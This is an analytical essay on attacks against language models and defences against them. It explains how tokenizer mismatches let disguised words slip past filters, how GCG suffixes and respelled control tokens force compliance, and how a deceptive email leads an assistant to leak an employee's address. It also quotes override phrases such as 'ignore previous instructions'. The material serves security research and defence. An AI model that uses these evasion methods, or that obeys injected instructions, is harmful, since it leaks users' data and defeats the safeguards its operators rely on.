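Many services put a smaller classifier in front of the main model to catch forbidden requests. The two often have different tokenizers, so an attacker can look for a spelling that the main model can interpret but the classifier cannot.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) studies this mismatch in systems that generate images from text. The filter's tokenizer has a fixed list of word pieces. If one letter of a word is a look-alike outside that list, the tokenizer replaces the whole word with a single "unknown" token. The image generator's tokenizer works with bytes, the small units in which computers store characters, and preserves enough of the word for the generator to recover its meaning. The researchers replaced the letter e in three forbidden words with 31 look-alikes and inserted each result into ten prompts. Of the look-alikes, 20 produced the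 unknown token. For the shortest word, one unknown token left the filter with no trace of the word. With a longer word, the rest of the sentence sometimes helped the filter to recover it.

The same text can be tokenised in several ways. In *Adversarial Tokenization*, Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025) give the example of the word "tokenization", which Llama 3's tokeniser normally splits into two pieces but could also split into three. They found that safety-trained models answered some harmful requests when the text was split in unusual ways. The models still understood the text, which fits a measurement by Zheng and colleagues, cited by Zhan and colleagues, that Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its performance when its input was split at random. A user can choose the split if the service accepts token numbers directly, but not if it accepts only text, because the server then does the splitting.

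The remedy is for the classifier and the model to share a tokenizer and read the same tokens. The operator then needs a classifier built for that model instead of a general-purpose filter he could buy, and he may have to retrain it whenever he changes models. Even with a shared tokenizer, a small classifier cannot understand everything that a large model understands.

### Strings found by optimisation

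In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the search for strings that make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient or GCG, adds a run of tokens s to the request x and chooses the opening words y of a compliant answer. It then searches for the s that minimises

L(s) = −log P(y | x, s).

This makes the compliant opening as likely as possible, and a model that has begun to comply often continues. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method uses the model's weights to estimate which replacements would lower L, tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish, so it has no meaning for an attacker to paraphrase.

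GCG became the standard reference for such attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) found it in 376 of 932 security papers, under 29 names. But it has practical limits. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues) compares nine methods in this family. Six need the target's weights, and the other three rely on a substitute model. Of the nine, the six that manipulate only tokens produce fewer than ten variants for a given goal. Most of the other attacks in the survey rewrite the whole prompt, which takes less computation and needs only the public chat interface.

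Attacks can still succeed after a model's real control tokens are removed, if the attacker searches for other ways to spell the control marks. Zhan and colleagues tested between 115 and 133 alternative spellings on each model under this defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best of six simple respellings succeeded in 52.8 per cent of cases and the best spelling from the larger search in 92.2 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent when the real tokens were not removed. On GLM-4.5, the search raised success from 26.3 to 70.4 per cent. On three of the four models, the best spelling replaced each mark with an ordinary token that the model represents by similar numbers. A tokenizer cannot ban such tokens without damaging normal text.

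Operators can also look for text that is too improbable to be normal writing. A common measure is perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)).

Perplexity is low when a language model finds each token easy to predict and high for a string of unrelated fragments. Calculating it requires running a language model over the input. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token instead to detect ciphers and other disguised text. Tokenizers store common sequences of letters as single tokens, so ordinary prose has more characters per token than scrambled text. The tokenizer has to split the text anyway, so the test adds almost no computation.

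Both tests can reject honest messages, because a list of part numbers or a sentence in a rare language may also look improbable. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more of these messages. Averaging over a long document can hide a short attack string, so the operator has to check the document in sections. An attacker who knows about the tests can make readability part of his search, though this takes more computation and leaves fewer strings to choose from.

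## How an attack through meaning works

A check on form can't detect an attack written as an ordinary email in ordinary characters. The false courier's story worked this way. Security engineers often start explaining such attacks with the confused deputy, a much older kind of accident.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the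 output replaced the billing records.

The compiler is the deputy of the title. It ran with two authorities, its own and the customer's, and could not specify which one applied to which file. Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and give permission to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each customer would supply one for his own output. A customer with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

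The shop's chatbot is also a deputy. It had access to every customer's address and used that access on behalf of the courier, who had none.

### The argument of the National Cyber Security Centre

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. He is a technical director at the centre. His argument runs as follows:

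1. A database does different things with commands and data. It carries out a command, and it stores data or uses it in a query.
2. Because of this difference, parameterised queries can keep a visitor's text out of the command, whatever the text contains.
3. A language model does only one thing with its input, which is to predict the next token. It has no separate operation for instructions.
4. Defences for language models therefore try to impose a distinction on a technology that has none, so they may never work as completely as parameterised queries do.

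One example is a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview, and the model may follow it.

David C concludes that engineers should regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". They can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks less likely or less harmful. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few were protected against it.

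Next-token prediction does not by itself rule out a boundary between instructions and data. Computer memory stores both code and data as bits, but processor designers allowed software to mark regions of memory as non-executable, as Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*. A next-token predictor could likewise give different predictions for the same words depending on a mark that shows where they came from. However, the mark is hard to enforce. A processor will not run code from a marked region, whereas in a language model the mark is one more input to a learned function, so its effect depends on training.

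### Measuring the separation

Zverev and colleagues measured how well models keep instructions and data apart. They treat a model g as a function of two arguments, an instruction s and some data d. To these they add a probe x, a short extra task. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ],

where D measures the difference between two distributions of outputs and E is the average over many combinations of s, d and x. In the first term the probe is in the data, so the model should only process it. In the second it is in the instruction, so the model should carry it out. A model that simply joined its two arguments together would score zero.

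Nobody can compute D over all possible outputs, so the researchers use a substitute. Each probe has a witness, a word that is very likely to appear if the model carries out the probe and very unlikely otherwise. In one example, the model has to judge the sentiment of a text about a disappointing product launch. The text ends by asking what a group of crows is called, so the witness is "murder".

The practical separation score is based only on the probes that a model carries out when they are in the instruction. It is the share of these that the model does not carry out when they are in the data. Suppose a model carries out 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Its utility score, the share of all probes that it carries out when they are in the instruction, is 80 per cent.

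The test has 9,160 examples. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Separation, no defence | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no defence | Utility, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 | 95.3 | not tested | 83.3 | not tested |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 | 49.8 | 98.4 | 86.0 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 | 62.6 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| Average of seven open models | 37.5 | 52.6 | 95.5 | 67.8 | 50.0 |

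More capable models did not do better. Without a defence, GPT-3.5 scored 56.6 per cent, far above GPT-4, possibly because a stronger model can handle both tasks at once. GPT-4 improved greatly when the prompt explained which part was data, but it still answered hundreds of probes in the data, and it had also helped to write the test. Fine-tuning separated instructions from data best but did the most damage to the models' usefulness. The fine-tuned Llama-2 carried out so few probes, wherever they appeared, that its high separation score is weak evidence of its value as an assistant.

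Those models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) placed each injected task in the data in several ways, and the undefended Qwen3.6-27B carried out 98.9 per cent of the tasks at least once. They also found the witness words unreliable, because a program searching for "cat" finds it in "indicate". Among 1,024 outputs they checked by hand, the word search had falsely detected 67 attacks.

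The score measures only whether a model carries out a task it finds in the data. A model could score 100 per cent and still accept a false statement in that data.

### Building a boundary into the model

Developers have tried to train the boundary in. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe how OpenAI trains a model to respect the ranking of system, developer, user and tool messages, known as the instruction hierarchy. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the i-th role's instructions allow. Working down the ranking,

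Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response remains, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each role can restrict the model's responses, but the model ignores an instruction that conflicts with one from a higher-ranking role. In training, a second model writes lower-ranking messages meant to break a rule, tries them on the model being trained and revises them. A short program then checks the answer, for example by searching it for a secret PIN. In some tasks the password is not confidential, so a model that refuses every question about passwords gets a lower score.

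To test the result, OpenAI paid 127 people to attack it and offered bounties for success. They succeeded on 36.2 per cent of tasks with the original GPT-5-Mini and on 11.7 per cent with the trained version. When the trained model also checked its own answers for violations, the rate fell to 7.1 per cent. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary use, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 was 66 per cent, down from 71 per cent for the original.

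An instruction hierarchy determines which instruction a model should follow when instructions conflict. A lie need not create such a conflict, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could still give the address to the person posing as a courier.

Another approach, structured queries, imitates parameterised queries more closely. Software puts untrusted text in a separate type of message, and developers train the model to ignore any instructions in it. A filter also removes control tokens from the untrusted text. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), the later method SecAlign keeps this layout but uses preference training to teach the model to favour the trusted instruction over the injected one.

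These methods can look almost perfect in tests with fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) reduced the success rate against Qwen3.6-27B from about 27 to 2.2 per cent. Chen and colleagues then allowed an attacking model up to 800 attempts per task, with revisions along the way. They compared Meta-SecAlign with their own training method, SecPO:

| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
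|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks succeed, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack succeeds within 800 attempts, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attacks close in meaning to the task succeed | 58.8% | 55.1% | 12.3% |
| Model completes its task without an attack, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

SecPO differs from the earlier training in two respects. Its training examples include injections that an attacking model has refined in up to 240 attempts. It also changes the reference that keeps the model from drifting too far during training. Meta-SecAlign keeps the model close to the undefended version's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is insecure. SecPO instead aims for

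π(y | input with injection) = π₀(y | same input without injection),

where π is the new model, π₀ is the undefended one and y is any answer. In other words, the injection should make no difference to the answer.

The result for 800 attempts comes from only 80 cases, so 8.8 per cent represents seven successes. Attacks close in meaning to the task are a harder test of understanding. In one, an injection asks a medical assistant to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. Chen and colleagues assume throughout that software indicates to the model which text to trust. They exclude tasks in which the model should follow instructions in the data, such as doing whatever an email asks.

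*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) also changes the architecture. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word is represented differently in data than in an instruction. From the first layer onwards, a simple classifier could tell instructions from data with perfect accuracy. Separation scores rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points across the models, without any training on attacks. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent in one test, but only from 45 to 36 per cent in another.

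This result qualifies the NCSC's argument. Engineers can build a distinction between instructions and data into a language model, but the later layers won't necessarily use it.

### An email about an employee

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a routine message from a colleague. The writer mentions last Thursday's meeting and some restructuring documents that the recipient supposedly raised there, which makes the email seem part of work already in progress.

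Three tasks follow. Two of them, finishing some job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance team, are ordinary office work and make the third look ordinary too. The third is to find an employee's full name and address and save them. The attacker suggests looking in a message from HR or among the latest emails. He doesn't need to know anything about the employee, because the assistant can search the mailbox.

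The writer then tells the owner that if he uses an assistant for his email, it can retrieve the employee's profile automatically and is fully authorised to do so through approved systems. Without this claim, the model might stop or consult its owner about permission. Nothing in the email proves that anyone gave permission.

Finally, the attacker tells the assistant to submit the name and address to a "compliance validation system". This step discloses the data. The bureaucratic name makes the disclosure look like a duty, and the promise that the system will verify the details gives the assistant a reason to send them.

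The user's request helped the attacker. The user had asked for deep research on the day's emails and told the assistant to check every source that might have information about his "new employee process". A system that holds employee profiles sounded like such a source, so the email seemed to help with the task.

OpenAI reports that the attack worked 50 per cent of the time with this prompt but does not give the number of trials. Five successes in ten trials would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 81 per cent for the true rate, while fifty in a hundred would narrow it to about 40 to 60 per cent. The figure also does not show how often the email would work on a user who had asked for something narrower, such as a list of the day's meetings.

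### Why a filter has to detect a lie

OpenAI says that input filters, sometimes called AI firewalls, usually miss fully developed attacks like this one, because they have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

Suppose a company does use an outside service to check its employees' addresses. Its HR department could send the same email, with only the destination changed. The meeting would have taken place, the company would have approved the service, and the assistant would have permission to use it. A filter that reads only the email cannot verify any of this. If it blocks the attacker's message because of its wording, it will also block the honest one.

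Searching for suspicious phrases does not solve the problem because, as David C warns, an attacker can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways. A filter that rejected every email discussing what an assistant may do would catch the published example, but the attacker could then leave out that passage and describe the submission as a normal step in hiring.

The company can supply some of the missing context, such as a list of approved services. Before the assistant sends anything, a program can check the destination against this list, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing the email was.

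### Limiting what a deceived model can do

OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that some deception will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to or threaten him, so the company's software limits the refunds he can give and flags possible phishing emails.

OpenAI uses source-sink analysis to decide where an agent needs such limits. An attack needs both a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink, which is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the employee example, the source is the inbox and the sink is the ability to send data to an outside address. An email assistant has to read the inbox, so the sink is the better place for a limit.

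Following a link can be a sink too, because a web address can carry data. If an assistant adds the employee's name to the address of a page and opens it, whoever runs the site receives the name. The address of an image in a chatbot's answer can leak data in the same way when the chat window loads the image automatically.

ChatGPT has a control for this called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the assistant to find another way. OpenAI says most attacks it knows of fail earlier because the model refuses, but it publishes no success rates for the refusals or for Safe Url.

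Confirmation depends on an attentive user. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful person may miss data hidden in non-printing characters, and checking an email through a voice interface is harder than reading it on a screen. In the employee example, a request to send an address to a compliance service might also look reasonable to the user, who has read the same email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes letting the agent ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted data instead of approving individual actions.

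### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

A stricter approach is to ensure that untrusted text cannot trigger a harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs based on this principle. In the simplest, the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A support chatbot of this kind might only be able to send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the password settings.

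Other designs let the agent do more by fixing its plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to his boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the text of the email.

Debenedetti and colleagues extended this idea in 2025 with a system called CaMeL, which works in four steps:

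1. A privileged model, which never sees untrusted text, turns the user's request into a short program.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step requires someone to interpret untrusted text, the software passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools.
4. The software stores the answer in a variable. The program can pass the variable to a tool, but the privileged model never sees its contents.

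CaMeL can also label each value with its origin and check the labels against a policy before a tool uses the value.

With this design, the attack on the employee's data should fail. A program for researching the day's emails would search, read and summarise them, and none of these steps requires submitting anything to an outside service. The attacker could still distort the summary.

David C recommends a rule with a similar effect, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't read the company's personnel files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This is close to Hardy's remedy, which removed the excess authority that made a bad request dangerous, without making the compiler any better at judging requests. The contrast between a compiler that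 can be fixed and a model that can't is therefore too sharp, because engineers can apply the same fix to the system around the model. The shop, for example, could limit its chatbot to the orders of the customer who has logged in.

Some tasks don't fit such rules. A user may ask an assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is fixed (read the email, search the mailbox, send a reply), but the email determines what the assistant searches for, and the reply goes to its sender. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an attacker could use a hidden injection to make the assistant look for further secrets and include them in the reply.

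A fixed plan also gives no protection against false information. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that corrupt the data used in an agent's actions without changing which actions it intends to take. Separating the two models, as CaMeL does, reduced the attacks' success rate from 49.1 to 25.0 per cent. Tracking the origin of data reduced it only slightly further, to 23.1 per cent. One reason was a repairable fault in the program, which lost the origin labels when the quarantined model extracted values from a tool's response. But the quarantined model also extracted wrong values when attackers imitated the marks that separate pieces of data, and origin labels cannot show that a value is wrong.

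### What these designs cost

Restricting an agent makes it less useful, but the size of the loss varies widely between studies. *AgentSys* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with the small model GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL used 6.09 million tokens and scored 29.97 on a combined measure of usefulness and security, while the undefended agent used 0.82 million tokens and scored 44.06. However, *AgentSys* presents a competing system, and a small model may be poor at writing the programs that CaMeL needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which enforces limits outside the model, reports a loss of 8.6 percentage points in usefulness on AgentDojo with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. It also describes 14 cases in which the attacker's action was of the same type as the legitimate task, so a rule about types of action could not separate the two.

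The loss can be greater when an agent has to change its plan as it works. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests such tasks. Undefended GPT-4o completed about half of them under attack, and every defence tested on it sharply reduced that share. Fixed plans are particularly unsuited to these tasks because the agent cannot know in advance what it will need to do. Training may avoid the problem. Chen and colleagues found that, without an attack, Qwen3.6-27B completed 71.7 per cent of the AgentDyn tasks both before and after SecPO training.

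Better comparisons would need more complete measurements. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 92 papers on defences, of which only 18 reported security, usefulness, token use and delay together. Comparing defences on usefulness alone also puts designs like CaMeL at a disadvantage, because it ignores the guarantee they can provide. If the labels and policies are correct, these designs can guarantee that untrusted text will not trigger a forbidden action, which no trained model can.

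### How far the comparison with people holds

OpenAI treats these attacks as social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaching security, and advises developers to ask what controls a human agent would need in the same position. The comparison is misleading about how models fail, because an attacker who manipulates an employee usually has to make him believe something false. The models that answered the question about crows simply carried out a request in a text they were supposed to classify, and nothing had deceived them. In another example from Zverev and colleagues, an email program built on a Phi-3 model had instructions to summarise emails and never to act on requests in them. When a harmless message about a team event asked for a confirmation, the program sent one, and better lie detection would not have prevented this.

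People also have resources that a model usually lacks. The recipient of the employee email would know whether he attended a meeting last Thursday, and could call HR. An employee who has refused a strange request will be suspicious of a slightly different version, but a model that starts each conversation afresh will not remember the first request, so an attacker can try hundreds of versions.

The advice to limit an agent's powers still holds, because a cap on refunds works whatever the reason for a bad decision. The comparison may also become more accurate as models improve. OpenAI observed that attackers turned to social engineering as models became less likely to follow bare commands, so the attacks that still work increasingly resemble those that work on people. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist them better than a person would, but gives no evidence.

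Developers who copied only the controls for human staff might overlook how easily an attacker can keep trying. David C advises operators to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker will probably have to refine his message before it works, and a series of failed calls can expose him while he is still trying.

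## Telling the two kinds apart

The courier's story and the forged control token are easy to classify, but many attacks on language models combine an unusual form with a persuasive meaning. To stop such an attack, an operator needs to know which of the two it depends on. If it depends on form, the operator can normalise the text or repair the tokenizer. If it depends on meaning, those repairs will achieve little, and the operator has to limit what a deceived model can do.

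### A working test

The test proposed here is a rule of thumb, not an established method. It has two steps:

1. Keep the meaning and vary the form. The tester rewords the attack, translates it or removes odd characters, but makes the same request for the same reason.
2. Keep the form and vary the meaning. He keeps the characters, layout and sentence pattern, but changes what the text says.

A semantic attack should survive the first step and fail at the second. A form-based attack should do the reverse.

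For the courier's story, the first step might produce a short note in Spanish about a wet label and urgent medicine. The second might replace the courier with a stamp collector who says that rain has ruined his album and that the customer is waiting for a bus. He asks for the same address in similar sentences but gives no reason to hand it over. If the attack is instead a bare demand for the address followed by a nonsense string found by optimisation, the first step respells the string, while the second keeps the string but demands the customer's telephone number.

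These counts are invented. They show successes in 100 attempts, and a bare demand with nothing added succeeds twice.

| Attack (invented counts) | Original | Same meaning, new form | Same form, new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's story | 60 | 54 | 3 |
| Demand with a nonsense string | 60 | 4 | 57 |
| False system message between imitation marks | 60 | 31 | 22 |

If o is the count for the original, v the count for the changed version and b the count for the bare demand, the share of the attack's effect that survives is

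(v − b) / (o − b).

The courier's story keeps 90 per cent of its effect (52/58) when the tester rewords it and 2 per cent when he changes its meaning. The nonsense string keeps 3 per cent when he rewords it and 95 per cent when he changes its meaning. The false system message keeps 50 and 34 per cent respectively, so its effect depends on both wording and meaning.

The drop from 60 to 54 could easily be chance, so the tester should also repeat the original to see how much its results vary. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. They also sent each original five times to two of the models, with randomness set as low as possible. The wording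 of the answers often changed, but no request went from a safe answer to an unsafe one.

Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests got a safe answer in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little, because different requests failed in different forms and some got safer answers, so a tester who compares only averages would miss these changes.

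### No paraphrase is exact

The main objection to the test is that no paraphrase keeps the meaning exactly. A blunt version of a polite request changes the relationship between the speakers, and a translation may lose a hint of urgency. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) concede in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a study of sentence patterns, that syntax is difficult to separate completely from semantics. Automatic rewording can be even less faithful to the original. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that replace words with synonyms in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The replacements often changed the meaning, and 38 per cent introduced grammatical errors.

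The objection matters more when a reworded attack fails than when it succeeds. If the courier still gets the address after twenty rough rewordings, he didn't need his original words. If the rewordings fail, the tester can't tell whether the original form mattered or the new versions lost part of the story. The tester can ask people who don't know the results whether each version still makes the same request for the same reason, and discard the versions that don't.

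Zhou and colleagues used a language model to check whether each version of a request kept the original intent. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to at least one version of 27.8 per cent of requests. When the researchers excluded versions that had lost the original intent, the figure fell only to 25.9 per cent. The figures for two other models did not change.

An operator can also accept some imprecision, because he wants to know whether a rule about form would stop the attack, and a real attacker will use rough paraphrases too.

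### The answer depends on the component

The same attack can work through form against one part of a system and through meaning against another. Suppose the shop puts a filter in front of its chatbot that rejects the phrase "ignore previous instructions". The filter depends on form, so an attacker can get past it by writing "disregard what you heard earlier". The model may follow either version, or a French one, because they mean the same. The command is therefore a semantic attack on the model, even though it deceives nobody. If developers had trained the model to refuse such commands using mainly the stock phrase, it might refuse that phrase but obey the reworded one. Its defence would then depend on form, though the attack would still work through meaning.

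Similarly, an attacker can assign a persona by telling the model to play an assistant that has no rules. A filter can search for typical openings such as "you are now", but the model responds to the description of the character. If the attack is semantic, it should still work when the description is reworded and fail when the character is harmless.

A tester should, however, try several harmless characters, because a single one may happen to help the attack. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave open models ordinary personality descriptions and left the text of the jailbreak unchanged. Describing the model as conscientious raised the success rate of one jailbreak on Llama-2-7B from 2 to 58 per cent. It raised the rate of another by only 4 points and had no effect on a third. Without a jailbreak, harmful requests failed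 under every description.

Suppose an attacker writes a request in Base64, a standard way of representing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. If a filter cannot decode Base64, the request gets past it because of its form. The filter would catch the same request in plain words, but it lets through any other forbidden request written in Base64. A model that can decode the text acts on its meaning, so another code that the model knows would work as well.

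The model may also refuse the plain demand and comply with the encoded one, perhaps because its refusal training contained few encoded examples. In that case the model can interpret both demands, but whether it refuses depends on their form. The operator should therefore run the test on the filter alone, the model without the filter, and the whole system.

### Other uses of the two words

Published classifications do not always follow this distinction. *AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) divides prompt injections into syntactic, contextual and semantic or social attacks. The syntactic group contains direct commands, personas, encoded text and instructions wrapped in data formats such as JSON. The semantic or social group contains emotional appeals, flattery, threats and fictional settings.

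Classifying commands and personas as "syntactic" is disputable because both still work when reworded. Wang also explains the persona attack by the model's tendency to follow instructions and stay in character, an explanation based on meaning. The scheme puts a persona without restrictions and a game without rules in different categories, although the two suggest much the same thing to the model.

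The grouping fits filters better because commands and personas often contain stock phrases. Wang counts an attack as successful if it passes a filter, whether or not a model would obey it. Encoded text passed the strictest filter most often, in 76 per cent of cases, but the target was a rule-based simulation, not a live model.

Wang did not measure the combined attacks but calculated their success rates as

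P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B) + ε,

where P(A) and P(B) are the success rates of the two separate attacks and ε is a bonus of 0.04 to 0.14 for how well they complement each other. Without the bonus, this is the chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds. A combined attack is a single text, though, and a filter that recognises either half can block all of it.

In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) classify attacks by what the attacker changes. Inserting stray symbols is syntactic, while replacing words with synonyms or rewriting a sentence is semantic. They count an attack as successful if the model does its task badly, so their success rates don't measure leaks. If replacing a word with a true synonym is enough to spoil an answer, the two-step test would instead classify the attack as form-based.

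Machine learning also has the term "semantic adversarial example", which Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, introduced for images. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model err. Given an image x, a classifier F and human vision Ω, the attacker looks for a new image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

Hosseini and Poovendran shifted the colours of photographs, so that a frog, for example, might turn purple. A person could still recognise the object, but a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 5.7 per cent.

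The equivalent in text is a paraphrase that changes a model's answer. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes how Ribeiro and colleagues searched for such paraphrases in 2018 and turned them into general rules, such as replacing "what" with "which" before a noun. In this tradition "semantic" refers to what the attacker preserves, so a semantic adversarial example is close to the opposite of a semantic attack in Libicki's sense. This is why Ivezic (2026) can write in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* that semantic attacks are not prompt injection. OpenAI's example of the email about an employee is both a prompt injection and a semantic attack in Libicki's sense.

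### Refusal that depends on grammar

The two-step test treats form and meaning as separate properties of the input, but a model may not process them separately. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models that refused a harmful request in the present tense could answer it in the past tense. They suggest that refusal training contains too few past-tense examples. The same training carried over well to other languages and some encodings.

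In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) show that the past tense is one case of a wider weakness. They took 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms. As a mild example, "Explain how to pick a lock" could become "How did people pick locks?", "If someone wanted to pick a lock, how would they do it?" or "Instructions for picking a lock".

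The researchers sent every version ten times to each of 16 open models, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They measured ASR@10, the share of requests that received at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The conditional form had the highest ASR@10 on every model. Its increase over the command form ranged from 15 percentage points on Tulu-3 70B to 71 points on Apertus 8B. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the larger increase.

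Allowing ten attempts makes the difference look larger than it would to a user who asks once. On the small model Gemma-2 2B, the worst form added 60 points with ten attempts but 24 with a single answer and no randomness. Zhou and colleagues, who used one answer per request, tested a similar form. Their indirect questions reduced unsafe answers on three of five models and barely changed the rate on the other two. They tested different models and counted only answers with practically useful harmful content, so both results can be right.

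Klerings and colleagues then tested whether the models had failed to recognise harm in unfamiliar grammar. They averaged a model's internal activations separately for harmful commands and for harmless commands on similar subjects, and classified new requests by which average their activations were closer to. The classifier was right about 70 per cent of the time in all eight forms, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models therefore recognised harm about equally well across forms, though far from perfectly.

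To find out what else influenced refusal, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They searched the early layers of Gemma-2 2B for features that differed between commands and conditional sentences and strengthened the later signal to refuse. The best candidate's automatically generated label described it as imperative verbs and expressions of command.

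When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model refused all 97 of the harmful requests in other forms that it had previously answered. Strengthening random features produced refusals in about 18 per cent of cases. Weakening the feature had less effect. The model stopped refusing 23 per cent of the harmful commands, and only 8 per cent led to harmful content. Strengthening the feature also made the model refuse between 49 and 66 per cent of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, depending on the form. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend on apparent harm combined with a commanding form. Similar features had similar effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

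The researchers call the features purely syntactic, but the experiment does not establish this. A user who gives a command wants something done, whereas one who asks a conditional question may only be curious. The feature could represent the demand for action rather than the form of the verb, and strengthening it would have the same effect either way.

The training data offers a likely cause. In three open collections of training prompts, between 59 and 87 per cent of the English prompts ended in a command and not a question, depending on the collection and the stage of training. To test the connection, Klerings and colleagues trained an untuned Llama-3.1-8B in three ways: with no refusal examples, with refusal examples phrased only as commands, and with refusal examples in mixed forms. These are the resulting values of ASR@10, in per cent:

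| Form of the harmful request | No refusal examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Conditional | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Noun phrase | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive voice | 76 | 49 | 13 |

Mixed examples cut the success rate of harmful conditional requests from 85 to 8 per cent, but raised that of harmful commands from 0 to 23 per cent. The researchers report that the worst case fell to 8 per cent, but the highest rate for any form was still 23 per cent. One possible reason for the rise is that the mixed set contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training data still taught the model to obey them. Scores on general tests of ability hardly changed. The experiment is good evidence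 that the grammar of the training examples affects what a model refuses, but it used only a tenth of one collection, and the researchers do not offer mixed examples as a complete remedy.

### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

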